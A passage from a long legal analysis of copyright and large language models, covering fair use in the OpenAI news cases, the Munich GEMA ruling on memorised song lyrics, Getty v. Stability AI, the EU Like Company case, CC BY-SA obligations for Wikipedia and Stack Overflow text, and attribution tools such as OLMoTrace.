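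Sag's approach seems more persuasive. A developer defends copying whole articles by pointing to what the model does with them, so a court has to be able to examine what it does. But the government's separation of training from output has a practical advantage, because courts would not have to reconsider whether training was legal each time someone finds a new way to make a model reproduce text.

### Regurgitation and the four factors

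OpenAI's case on the first fair use factor, purpose, depends on regurgitation being an accident. OpenAI says it copied the articles to teach its models patterns of language and facts about the world, and trained the models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. If ChatGPT regularly reproduced articles for users, that purpose would look much more like republishing. The publishers reply that training on news and answering questions about it serve the same purpose as the original articles, which is to deliver news to readers. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that the publishers also argue the companies had no justification for the copying, because the companies' own experts admit the models could have learned to generalise without the publishers' articles.

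The second fair use factor, the nature of the work, tends to favour copying from factual writing. OpenAI cites items in the suit such as the snow totals for Colorado on one day in October 2023. Judge Stein had already held in April 2025 that two texts are not substantially similar in law if they share only facts and ideas. This factor therefore helps OpenAI much more when ChatGPT paraphrases than when it repeats a reporter's wording.

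Regurgitation matters most directly to the third fair use factor, the amount taken. OpenAI copied entire articles, which would normally count against it. But in the Google Books case, the federal appeals court for New York held that what matters is how much the copying makes available to the public, so a low regurgitation rate can excuse copying a complete work. Percentages can mislead here as well. In 1985 the Supreme Court rejected a fair use defence from *The Nation*, which had printed about 300 words of Gerald Ford's forthcoming memoirs, partly because the magazine had chosen the most important passages. Martin's 1,899 words would be a very small share of his novel but a long extract by that standard, though *The Nation* had also scooped an unpublished book.

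The fourth fair use factor is harm to the market for the original. A 43-word passage is unlikely to replace a subscription. OpenAI also says that Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired, examined individual users' browsing and found that adopting ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the publishers' sites. The Times has more subscribers than ever. The publishers' experts criticise the study but, according to OpenAI, offer no measurements of their own. The publishers answer that the defendants must disprove harm. OpenAI accepts that the party claiming fair use has the final burden of proof, but says that the copyright owner must first identify a market that the law protects. If the deleted logs leave important evidence missing, the outcome may depend on which side has the burden of producing evidence.

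### The comparison with Google Books

Google's book search showed up to three snippets per search, each three lines long. Experts for the authors who sued Google combined the results of many searches and recovered up to 16 per cent of a book. The appeals court accepted that the snippets might cause some lost sales but still found the use fair. Its decisions bind Judge Stein, which makes this ruling the most important precedent in the OpenAI case. OpenAI argues its position is stronger than Google's because Google displayed copied text on purpose while ChatGPT does so by accident, and because the publishers' experts recovered under 4.4 per cent of an article.

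The comparison is understated in one respect, because the 4.4 per cent average covers only the articles that yielded any copied text. Across all the works in the test, the average would be about 0.1 per cent (2.6 per cent of 4.4 per cent).

In other respects the two numbers measure different things. Sixteen per cent was the most anyone could gather from a system with fixed limits on what it displayed, while 4.4 per cent is an average. That average could result from one article in 23 being reproduced in full and the others yielding no more than a phrase. Google's snippets were also scattered through a book, so they were of little use to anyone who wanted to read it. A model continues from where the prompt stops, and a continuous passage is a better substitute for the original than the same number of words in fragments.

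In reply to the comparison, the publishers deny that the copying served a new purpose. They say the companies copied whole articles to provide the same thing that the publishers sell. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that they accuse the companies of seeking a world in which they can freely copy entire articles. The same appeals court has rejected fair use where a service delivered the content itself. In 2018 it ruled against TVEyes, which let subscribers watch unlimited clips of Fox News, and in 2024 against the Internet Archive, which lent complete books online. On the evidence about recalled text, ChatGPT is much closer to Google's snippets than to either of these services. Text that it fetches from live web pages raises a separate question. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side,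 in which it considers the training probably fair and the reproduction of fetched pages probably not.

### Bartz, Kadrey and Ross

The two California rulings of June 2025 favoured developers on training, but neither judge had much copied output to consider. The *Bartz* authors alleged no infringing output. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs' experts could get no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book from Meta's models, and the judge concluded that nobody could use the models to read the books. The authors suing OpenAI have evidence of much longer copying, including one passage nearly 40 times that length. But the evidence is still thin for most of the plaintiffs, because the longest passages all come from a single bestselling book.

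*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* should worry OpenAI because Ross lost even though its search tool's results contained none of the Westlaw headnotes behind it, which are short summaries of points of law. Because the headnotes didn't appear in the results, the trial judge found in 2025 that the third fair use factor favoured Ross, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Ross lost because its product threatened Westlaw's business and its opportunities to license data. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote the appeal opinion that upheld the result in September. She called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which Ross set out to compete directly with Westlaw by using its material for a highly similar purpose.

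Evidence that a model does not reproduce copied text therefore helps its developer but is not enough on its own. The publishers can argue that ChatGPT competes with newspapers for readers who want the news, even if it never repeats a sentence. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI says that *Ross* is different and that the publishers confuse training with web browsing, the feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current news. The Third Circuit's ruling in *Ross* does not bind a New York court, and it has critics. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

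Even if OpenAI won completely on training, the publishers could still challenge the copied replies, since OpenAI concedes that any particular output would need its own infringement analysis. US law lets the owner of a registered work claim between $750 and $30,000 for an ordinary infringement without proving loss. If each of the 24 passages infringed a separate article, the publishers could claim at most $720,000 for them within that range. The minimum for training on 10.8 million works would be $8.1 billion if the law counts every article separately. OpenAI disputes that it does, and also disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the articles.

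## GEMA v. OpenAI: song lyrics, and whether the model itself is a copy

In the New York cases, copied replies matter mainly as evidence of whether OpenAI's training was fair use, but a German court has treated the text inside the model as an infringement in itself. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies, one Irish and one American, over nine German song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favour, giving its reasons in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

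### Nine songs and a few plain questions

The nine songs include Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", two by Herbert Grönemeyer and three by Rolf Zuckowski. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained the two models at issue, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on the lyrics of all nine.

GEMA's lawyers gave ChatGPT prompts such as "What is the text of" a named song, "What is the refrain" and "Please also give me the first verse". They sent some to GPT-4 and others to custom agents running on GPT-4o. The models did not search the web, so the words had to come from their parameters. The answers contained changes to every lyric, but the court found all nine clearly recognisable.

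OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these answers. The lawyers had tried their prompts several times and had told the custom agents to act as experts who could reproduce any lyric in full. To show how a user can steer a chatbot, OpenAI submitted a riddle of thirteen tasks with one-word answers. One task asked for six times six, and another for the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper who won the 2014 World Cup with Germany (Neuer, which also means "new"). Joined together, the answers formed two lines from the refrain of "Atemlos" and two from another song in the case, "36 Grad". The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because it showed what a provoked output looks like and GEMA's questions were nothing like it.

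The court also ruled out chance as an explanation for the matches, because the lyrics were too long and complex. That reasoning holds for the lines the models reproduced, but the court also said that the models had taken in the lyrics completely. GEMA blamed the changed words in the output on random sampling. A changed word may equally mean that the model never stored the right one, and OpenAI described the answers for "36 Grad" and "Männer" as fragments. The models' token probabilities could have shown which explanation was right, but the court didn't need them because its order covers the lyrics "in whole or in part".

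### Why the court found a copy in the parameters

EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". German courts define a copy as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or with the help of a device.

OpenAI argued that no lyrics are fixed in its models. It said that no identifiable set of data embodies a lyric, because the parameters reflect patterns from the entire training set, and that the probability of a particular sequence of words arises only when the model processes a prompt. The judges answered by comparing the models to MP3 files, which are copies even though they discard part of a recording, and to progressive JPEGs, which scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. Because the models could demonstrably reproduce the lyrics, the judges saw no need to find a separate block of data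 for each song or to decide exactly how memorisation works.

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice refused to protect the taste of a cream cheese, because nobody can identify a taste precisely and objectively. Some scholars argue from that decision for a stricter rule on what counts as a copy. The Munich judges replied that the decision is about what counts as a work and does not narrow the meaning of a copy.

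The second requirement, perceptibility, was easy to meet because a simple question to the chatbot brought the text up on a screen. The court added that a model could contain a copy even if getting the text out took special knowledge or full access to the parameters.

### Why the mining exception did not help

OpenAI's fallback defence was the text and data mining exception. The court distinguished three phases: assembling the training data, training the model, and using it. It accepted that the exception applies to AI and allows developers to copy works to build a training set. But the exception covers only copies made for analysis, and a lyric that remains in a finished model serves no further analysis. OpenAI had weakened this defence by calling regurgitation a rare bug, because it is hard to argue that an accidental copy has a purpose.

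The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy. The exception gives authors no payment because analysing a text does not normally interfere with their ability to earn money from it. If it also covered memorised lyrics, songwriters would bear a risk that only the developer had created. The court therefore did not need to decide whether GEMA had validly reserved its rights.

The court said that if developers cannot technically prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works at all. Every large model that researchers have tested has memorised something, so a literal reading would reach far beyond the nine songs and put most commercial training outside the exception. The court did not need this point to decide the case, which makes it an obvious target on appeal.

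The court rejected OpenAI's other defences more quickly. OpenAI claimed the wider privilege for research organisations because its parent was a non-profit, but it did not claim to reinvest all its profits in research or to have a state-recognised public mission. The court also held that owners do not consent to AI training by putting lyrics online.

### Outputs, remedies and the appeal

OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the copying in the chatbot's answers because their prompts set it off. The court held the operator liable because it controls the copying. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but simple prompts do not transfer liability, as Thyagarajan writes in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. On this reasoning, a researcher who defeats a chatbot's safeguards to extract a novel might be the one who makes the copy in the output, but the developer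 would still be liable for the copy in the model.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in ChatGPT's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose the extent of the copying and the revenue from it, and pay damages in an amount still to be set. The court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters had violated their personality rights.

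OpenAI had warned that such an order might force it to close ChatGPT in Germany, because nobody can reliably remove a single text from a trained model. It asked for at least six months to adapt, or for permission to pay compensation instead. The court granted neither. GEMA may enforce each of the two prohibitions before the appeal ends if it posts €200,000 as security. The immediate effect is probably smaller than OpenAI's warning suggests, because the company had already withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025. The order's effect on later models depends on whether they have also memorised the lyrics.

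The appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, confirmed at the end of July that it was still under way. By then GEMA had also largely won a case in the regional court against Suno, which runs a music generator, over six songs, again including "Atemlos". Suno denies copying the songs directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. That judgment is not final either, and it only weakly supports the first because both come from the same court.

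### Why London decided differently

On 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs belonging to Getty Images. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about how the developer, Stability AI, trained the model, for lack of evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned.

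Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an "infringing copy" that someone else made. Getty argued that the model was such a copy because making it in Britain would have involved unlawful copying. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that a downloadable model could in principle qualify, even though it is not a physical object. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained the copyrighted work, and that Stable Diffusion had never contained Getty's images.

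The statutes explain only a little of the difference. English law defines copying as reproducing a work "in any material form", including electronic storage, and Parliament had amended it to implement the same EU directive that the Munich court applied. The statutes had more effect on what each claimant had to prove. OpenAI ran its models on servers in Germany, among other places, so GEMA could sue it directly for copying there. Getty could sue only over a model that had come from abroad.

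Evidence explains much more of the difference between the two cases. Getty chose not to argue that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, while GEMA presented lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. Getty's choice doesn't show that image generators never store training images, because Carlini and other researchers had already extracted such images from models of the same type in 2023.

Still, the two courts might disagree even on identical evidence. Smith described the parameters as the product of patterns learned in training. OpenAI gave a similar description in Munich, and the judges there found it irrelevant. If a model produced a near-exact copy of a photograph, an English court would have to decide whether Smith's description still held. Smith later gave Getty permission to appeal on the point.

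### What the EU Court could settle

The Court of Justice could resolve some of this for the Munich court, though not for the London court, since Britain has left the EU. The Court's first generative AI case is *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, says that Google trained the Gemini models on its articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court referred four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

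Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges independently before they rule, gave his view on 3 November 2026. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) recommends rejecting the training questions as hypothetical. Nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and the press publishers' right on which the company relies covers only online uses. Szpunar still discusses training, but warns that some of his views on it are provisional. He thinks the mining exception generally permits training, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

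That general rule does not contradict the Munich judgment, which also applies the exception to AI training. The dispute is over text that stays in the model after training. Szpunar discusses the trained model's status in a part of his opinion that he calls hypothetical, so the judges can decide the case without ruling on it. The Munich court had already cited his 2018 opinion in a music-sampling case for its definition of a copy.

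Szpunar would make infringement by a chatbot's answers depend on whether the chatbot gained unlawful access to an article, for example by getting round a paywall, and on whether its answer repeats the article's expression so fully that the user no longer needs the original. The provider would be responsible if such copying were inherent in its business model or if it had failed to take credible and effective countermeasures. This standard favours developers more than the Munich approach, under which a failed safeguard is no defence when a user has asked a plain question. But Szpunar was considering articles that Gemini fetches from the web, so his standard applies to memorised lyrics only by analogy.

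His opinion does not bind the judges, who are now deliberating. Their ruling will bind national courts that face a similar problem. If they decline the training questions, as he suggests, the Munich appeal court could refer its own question about memorised text. GEMA asked the regional court to refer such a question in 2025, but the court decided the case itself.

### A passage that appears once in a thousand tries

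In GEMA v. OpenAI, the model reproduced the lyrics in response to simple questions. It is harder to say whether a model contains a copy of a 50-token passage from a novel if it reproduces the passage verbatim only once in a thousand attempts, the threshold Cooper and colleagues used for Llama 3.1.

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. The US Copyright Act supports them to the extent that it defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed" and from which people can perceive it, if necessary with a machine. A rough calculation shows how much of the passage the model supplies. The most probable passage in the unseen novel that Cooper and colleagues tested had a chance of about 1 in 10 quadrillion. In bits of information, the two chances compare as follows:

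log₂(10¹⁶) ≈ 53 bits for the unseen passage, log₂(10³) ≈ 10 bits for the memorised one.

The model therefore holds about 43 of the 53 bits needed to pick out the passage, and the other ten have to come from chance. That seems enough to call the passage memorised. But Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition also requires the passage to be a substantial part of the work, and one passage of about 37 words may not be a substantial part of a novel.

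Lemley and Cooper think the Copyright Act leaves open whether a model is itself a copy, and they criticise the Copyright Office for declaring, without any case to support it, that whatever model weights contain is a fixed copy. They expect courts to ask whether the work is straightforward to extract. For someone using a chatbot, a passage that appears once in a thousand attempts would probably fail that test, because although a thousand short attempts cost little, a reader who does not already own the book cannot tell which of the thousand versions is correct.

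Someone who has downloaded the parameters is in a different position, because beam search often produces a near-verbatim copy of such a passage on the first try. The same model could then be a copy on a researcher's server but not behind a chat window, unless courts choose one kind of user as the standard. A better search method published after a model's release could also turn a lawful model into an infringing one without any change to its parameters. Lemley and Cooper call the result they predict unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

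OpenAI told the Munich court that its models do not store or copy specific training data. This argument fits a passage that a model reproduces once in a thousand attempts, since the output depends partly on the prompt and the random choice of tokens. But the argument has no threshold, so it applies equally to the first Harry Potter book, which Llama 3.1 70B wrote out almost completely from an opening of a few words. Because it cannot distinguish these two cases, it is of little use to a judge.

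It is unclear how the Munich judgment applies to the passage. Difficulty of extraction does not matter in principle, but the court relied on simple questions to establish memorisation, and a simple question would almost never make the model reproduce this passage. To prove memorisation, the copyright owner would need token probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot get for a closed model.

Cooper and Grimmelmann's approach seems the soundest starting point, because the parameters are what a developer copies and distributes. Ease of extraction fits better into the fair use analysis, where American courts already ask how much of a work reaches the public. European law has no general fair use defence, so judges there have more reason to be careful about what they call a copy.

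### What follows if a model is a copy

If the model itself is a copy, a developer could be liable even if its chatbot never showed anyone the text. An output filter would be no defence, and the small number of copied passages in OpenAI's chat logs would matter only for fair use. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted that the Munich ruling may let copyright owners sue separately over memorisation during training and over infringing outputs. No US court has yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of the works it has memorised. Judges in *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Kadrey* rejected the broader theory that a model is an infringing derivative work simply because of what its developer trained it on, which leaves open a claim over a particular memorised book.

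Developers of open-weight models would be more exposed to infringement claims than companies that sell access to a chatbot, because every download would be a further copy. The developer has no practical way to recall those copies. A business that installed Llama 3.1 70B on its own server would be reproducing most of a Harry Potter novel, probably without knowing it, and ignorance is no defence to copyright infringement in the United States. The reasoning about OpenAI's servers would apply to anyone who ran such a model in Germany, where fair use would not be available as a defence.

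The US Copyright Act also lets courts order, in a final judgment, the destruction of infringing copies and of articles "by means of which" someone may reproduce them. A judge might therefore order a model destroyed without deciding whether it is a copy. But the power is discretionary, and few judges would likely destroy an entire model over one memorised book if damages could compensate the author.

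GEMA did not ask for the model to be destroyed, but the order it won could have a similar effect if OpenAI is right that it cannot remove a single text. OpenAI would then have to train a new model without the lyrics, keep the old one out of Germany or buy a licence. OpenAI accused GEMA of suing to force it to take a licence, which GEMA denied. The court found that the suit was not abusive, because a collecting society has a legitimate interest in selling licences and stopping unlicensed use.

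## Wikipedia and Stack Overflow: text that may be reused only with credit and on the same terms

Unlike the songwriters in the Munich case, who had not given OpenAI permission to copy their lyrics, Wikipedia's volunteer editors let anyone copy their articles, even for profit. So do the programmers who answer questions on Stack Overflow, the largest site in the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer forums. Both groups use the CC BY-SA (Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike) licence, which allows reuse only with credit and on the same terms. The two sites are among the largest bodies of text under this licence, and AI developers want both. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* reports that AI companies now routinely download the whole of Wikipedia for training. A developer whose model repeats a paragraph from either site without naming the source may be breaking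 the licence, even though a link can be enough to give credit.

### What the licence requires

Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation that writes these licences, published the current version, 4.0, in 2013. This version allows anyone to copy and share a text, in whole or in part, and to make and share adapted versions.

Anyone who shares the text must keep the author's name, the copyright notice, the licence notice and the disclaimer of warranties, if the author supplied them, and must link to the original where practicable. They must also link to the licence and note any changes. In its FAQ, Creative Commons counts taking an excerpt as a change, but not correcting a typo. Any reasonable form of credit will do, and one link to a page with the required information may be enough. Wikipedia's terms of use accept a link to the article, whose edit history lists the contributors.

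Share-alike applies only to "adapted material", which means text derived from the original and modified in a way that needs the copyright owner's permission. A translation is the standard example. Someone who publishes a translation of a Wikipedia article must license their own contribution under CC BY-SA, in the same or a later version, or under a licence that Creative Commons has approved as compatible. According to Creative Commons' *ShareAlike interpretation*, placing an unmodified work beside unrelated material does not create an adaptation. An office that translates an article for its own staff does not have to meet the share-alike condition unless it publishes the translation.

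People who share the text may not add terms or technical locks that stop recipients from doing what the licence allows. They may require a password or a subscription fee, because these limit who receives the text and not what recipients can do with it. A paid chatbot can therefore show Wikipedia text to its subscribers.

A reuser who breaks a condition loses the licence automatically. Under version 4.0 the licence returns if the reuser fixes the breach within 30 days of discovering it, though the author can still claim for the period of the breach. Earlier versions have no such grace period, and they cover much of Stack Overflow, where posts from before May 2018 carry version 3.0 or 2.5. Someone who reused one of those answers without credit would need the author's express permission to regain the licence.

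### Uses that need no licence

These conditions bind only people who need the copyright owner's permission, so they do not apply to uses covered by fair use or another exception. If a US court accepts training as fair use, the developer does not have to credit Wikipedia for the training copies. The EU exception for text and data mining has the same effect on copies made for analysis. Credit and share-alike are also required only when the material is shared publicly, so private training triggers neither.

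The licence's conditions do not apply to an excerpt too small for copyright to cover. But Creative Commons warns that small excerpts can add up, for example when a blogger quotes a poem one line at a time across several sections of a post. It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot that gives a thousand users a different sentence each from the same article, since each user receives very little but the developer has shared most of the article.

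### Sixty words in a chatbot's answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the history of a bridge, and 60 of the 500 words in the answer come from a Wikipedia article that the chatbot does not mention. In the United States the developer would probably plead fair use, and the plea might well succeed for 60 words from a factual article. Nobody would then have to follow the licence's terms. The table covers the case where no exception applies and the 60 words are original enough for copyright.

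| What the answer does with the 60 words | Credit | Share-alike for the passage | Share-alike for the other 440 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies them exactly | Due | No, but the passage stays under CC BY-SA | No |
| Rewords them but keeps much of the author's expression | Due, with a note of the changes | Yes, if the rewording counts as an adaptation | Only if the whole answer derives from the article |
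| Gives the same facts in new sentences | Not due | No | No |

The exact copy does not trigger share-alike because nobody has adapted it. Creative Commons treats a larger work that contains an unaltered excerpt as an adaptation only if the work is based on and derived from the source. An answer that includes the passage among material from elsewhere does not meet that test, but if the other 440 words condense the same Wikipedia article, the whole answer may be an adaptation.

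A provider may break the ban on added restrictions even when its chatbot gives credit. Some providers' terms forbid customers from using the chatbot's answers to develop a competing model. CC BY-SA allows that use of the 60 words, so the terms would add a restriction. The provider could probably solve the problem by exempting third-party text from its terms.

Whether the reworded passage needs permission depends on how much of the author's expression survives. Anyone may repeat the opening date and the engineer's name, but if the new version follows the article's choice and order of details and keeps some of its phrasing, it probably needs permission. Share-alike requires the developer to license its own copyright in the changes. US law grants copyright only to human authors, however, so if a machine did the rewording, the developer may have nothing to license. Creative Commons also says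 that a modification generally counts as an adaptation only if it shows enough new creativity for copyright. A US court could therefore decide that the passage is a modified copy rather than an adaptation, in which case it would still need credit and a note of the changes.

The developer commits the first breach by supplying the passage without credit. The licence's definition of sharing includes making material available so that people can reach it at a time and place they choose, which describes a public chatbot well, although a court might doubt that an answer to one person is sharing with the public. On the Munich court's reasoning, the developer would be responsible, because the user asked an ordinary question.

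A user must give credit when posting the answer on a website, but not when only reading it or circulating it within a company. The user will probably not know that part of the answer comes from Wikipedia, but in the United States that ignorance can at most reduce the damages. The user does not need the developer's permission, because under the licence each recipient gets an offer directly from the author. If an editor complains and the user adds a link within 30 days, the user regains the licence. The developer can also add a link to that one conversation, but the model may later produce the same passage for someone else.

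In practice, few people are in a position to sue. Wikipedia's contributors keep the copyright in what they write, so the Wikimedia Foundation usually cannot enforce it for them. US law also requires the owner of an American work to register it before suing, and hardly any editors register theirs.

### Whether share-alike reaches the model

If a model trained on Wikipedia counted as adapted material, anyone who published the model would have to license it under CC BY-SA. The licence's wording gives this reading some support, because adapted material includes anything "derived from or based upon" the original in which the original has been transformed. The purpose of share-alike supports it too. *Share Alike and ML*, a University of Amsterdam study by Szkalej and Senftleben, describes such clauses as a mechanism that many commons projects rely on to prevent the misappropriation of open knowledge.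 In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) object that a handful of rich companies turn volunteers' labour into proprietary models worth billions, but they propose a settlement among everyone affected rather than a lawsuit over the licence.

The same definition also creates the main difficulty, because it covers only modifications that need the copyright owner's permission. Facts and patterns of language fall outside copyright, and the wider derivative-work theory failed in *Andersen* and *Kadrey*. That leaves the passages a model has memorised, where the Munich court's comparison with MP3 files supports a duty to give credit more than a share-alike duty. Under CC BY-SA, a change of format that the licence permits never creates adapted material. A company that published a model containing a memorised Wikipedia article would then be sharing a copy of the article and would have to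 credit it, but could choose its own licence for the rest of the model.

If European authors reserved their rights against text and data mining, commercial developers would need the licence to train on their text, but the authors would still have to show that the published model contains or adapts it.

Even if models trained on CC BY-SA text counted as adaptations of it, the companies that Khattar and Kostakis criticise could avoid the share-alike terms. The licence does not oblige anyone to publish an adaptation, so a company that sells access to a chatbot could keep its parameters private. The terms would instead restrict developers of open-weight models. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for instance, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and Meta could not impose that condition on an adaptation of CC BY-SA text. Creative Commons also has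 a share-alike licence that prohibits commercial use. Adaptations of text under that licence must keep the prohibition, while adaptations of CC BY-SA text may not add it, so a model that counted as an adaptation of both could not be published without breaching one of the licences.

### Creative Commons, Wikimedia and Stack Overflow

In its 2025 guidance on AI training, Creative Commons says that its credit and share-alike conditions apply only to public sharing that needs copyright permission. For developers who want to respect the licences even where the law doesn't oblige them to, it suggests linking to the training dataset as credit and releasing any model or output based on share-alike text under the same CC licence. It admits that this probably goes beyond what the law requires. It also says that similar output is the only way to detect memorisation, which is not true of open-weight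 models, since the experiments on Llama measured it from token probabilities.

In June 2025 Creative Commons also proposed CC Signals, a separate way for people to state what they expect from AI developers who use their work. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the draft offered four stipulations and that an author could apply up to two of them to a file. One called for developers to cite the training dataset and for chatbots to cite and link to content they refer to in an answer.

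Supporters of open licensing told Creative Commons that stating a preference changes little if nobody can enforce it. In *Update on CC Signals* (2026), the organisation accepted this criticism but explained that it would not rewrite its licences instead, because the licences cover only copyright and similar rights and reusers rely on their being standard. Some supporters regard any attempt to control uses outside copyright as a betrayal of the open movement, while others consider it essential. Creative Commons holds that expanding copyright is not the solution. It had planned a first test version of CC Signals for November 2025, but after a meeting in Chicago in November 2026, it expected to release one early in 2027.

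Creative Commons' *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, announced on 3 September 2026, still recommends that authors choose the most flexible licence that suits their goals. A stricter one may hinder human readers without stopping AI developers, who often don't need the licence. According to Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance*, the only guaranteed way to keep a work out of AI is not to share it.

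*Wikipedia tells AI companies to stop scraping and start paying* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation called on AI companies to credit its volunteers and to use its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, instead of scraping the site. Human visits were falling while automated traffic rose sharply. Wikimedia Enterprise's first customers, in 2022, were Google and the Internet Archive. In January 2026 the Foundation announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, according to *AI Giants Share Wikipedia’s Costs*. The licence already gives these companies permission, so they are paying for convenient access. The Foundation's attribution framework recommends ways to credit Wikimedia content in search results, apps and AI assistants. Credit brings readers back to the site, and some of them become editors or donors.

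In April 2023 Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told Wired that AI companies breach the licence when they sell models, because they cannot credit every contributor whose answers they trained on. By Creative Commons' analysis this goes too far, since training on an answer does not share it with the public. The claim is much stronger for answers that a model repeats. In 2024 Stack Overflow signed deals that gave Google and OpenAI access to its data, and OpenAI promised attribution in ChatGPT. Some contributors tried to remove their answers in protest, but CC licences cannot be revoked.

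Since July 2024 Stack Exchange has also asked people who download its data to confirm that they will not use it to train large language models. Creative Commons says in its FAQ that a website's terms may bind visitors to the site but don't become part of the licence. Someone who got the same data elsewhere could ignore the condition.

### Why a model loses the source

Training makes an enormous number of tiny changes to each parameter, in response to many different texts, and keeps no record of which text caused which change. Contributors' names may also be missing from the training data, because Wikipedia lists them in an article's edit history and not in the article, and developers often delete licence notices from web pages as clutter before training. A model trained on an article without those names could not supply the credit even if it recalled the text perfectly.

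Researchers have looked for ways to trace an output back to its sources from outside. One approach is to ask which training texts, if removed, would have changed the answer. Retraining the model without each text in turn would settle the matter, but no developer could afford it. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, using a matrix that records how each parameter interacts with every other. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI*, an article by Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan from July 2026, points out that many current models have more than 3 trillion parameters. The matrix would need

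(3 × 10¹²)² = 9 × 10²⁴ entries,

or 36 trillion terabytes at four bytes each. Approximate versions are fairly accurate for small models but quickly become unreliable as models grow, and different methods tend to disagree about the importance of a source. Even a correct answer would identify a stretch of training text that probably carries no author's name.

Retrieval avoids most of this difficulty because the system can identify the page it fetched. Still, Hardinges and Bejan cite a study in which more than 30 per cent of answers from leading search-enabled models gave no source. The study's researchers blamed design choices more than technical limits.

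### What OLMoTrace can credit

A developer can also search the training data for the words of the answer. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, does this with OLMoTrace, a tool for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, indexed all 4.6 trillion tokens of that data, using the same kind of sorted index with which Carlini and colleagues counted duplicates in the Pile. When a user asks for a trace, the software works as follows:

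1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear verbatim somewhere in the training data. A stretch cannot continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, favouring long ones with rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, it keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten training documents for each stretch. If more than ten contain it, the software picks ten at random.
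4. It merges overlapping stretches and combines excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and the answer together.

The first three steps, which are the slow part, took 4.46 seconds on average on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics chips. The index needs 40 terabytes of disk space. A large AI company could afford this for its own training data, so cost does not explain why commercial chatbots lack such a feature. A stronger reason may be the risk, noted by Liu, Blanton and colleagues, that the tool could expose copyrighted material in the training data.

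In the bridge example, OLMoTrace would probably find the exact copy. It would highlight each copied sentence separately and show documents that contain it, usually with the address of the original web page, which would often be enough for a link. But popular Wikipedia articles have many copies online. If 200 documents in the training data contained a sentence, Wikipedia's own page would have a 5 per cent chance of being among the ten documents shown. The user would also have to find out which licence applies.

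Rewording makes OLMoTrace less effective. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a rival tool on snippets of seven tokens but far worse on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because every changed name broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared. Replacing a few words in prose would probably cause the same problem, so the tool would be least useful for the kind of passage to which share-alike might apply.

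A match can also make it look as if credit is owed when it isn't. In one of the researchers' examples, a model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data. Nobody owns that fact, and the model could have written the sentence without relying on any particular page. Liu, Blanton and colleagues therefore warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it. OLMoTrace is best at finding documents that may deserve credit, and a person or another program must then decide which ones do.

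### The Common Pile

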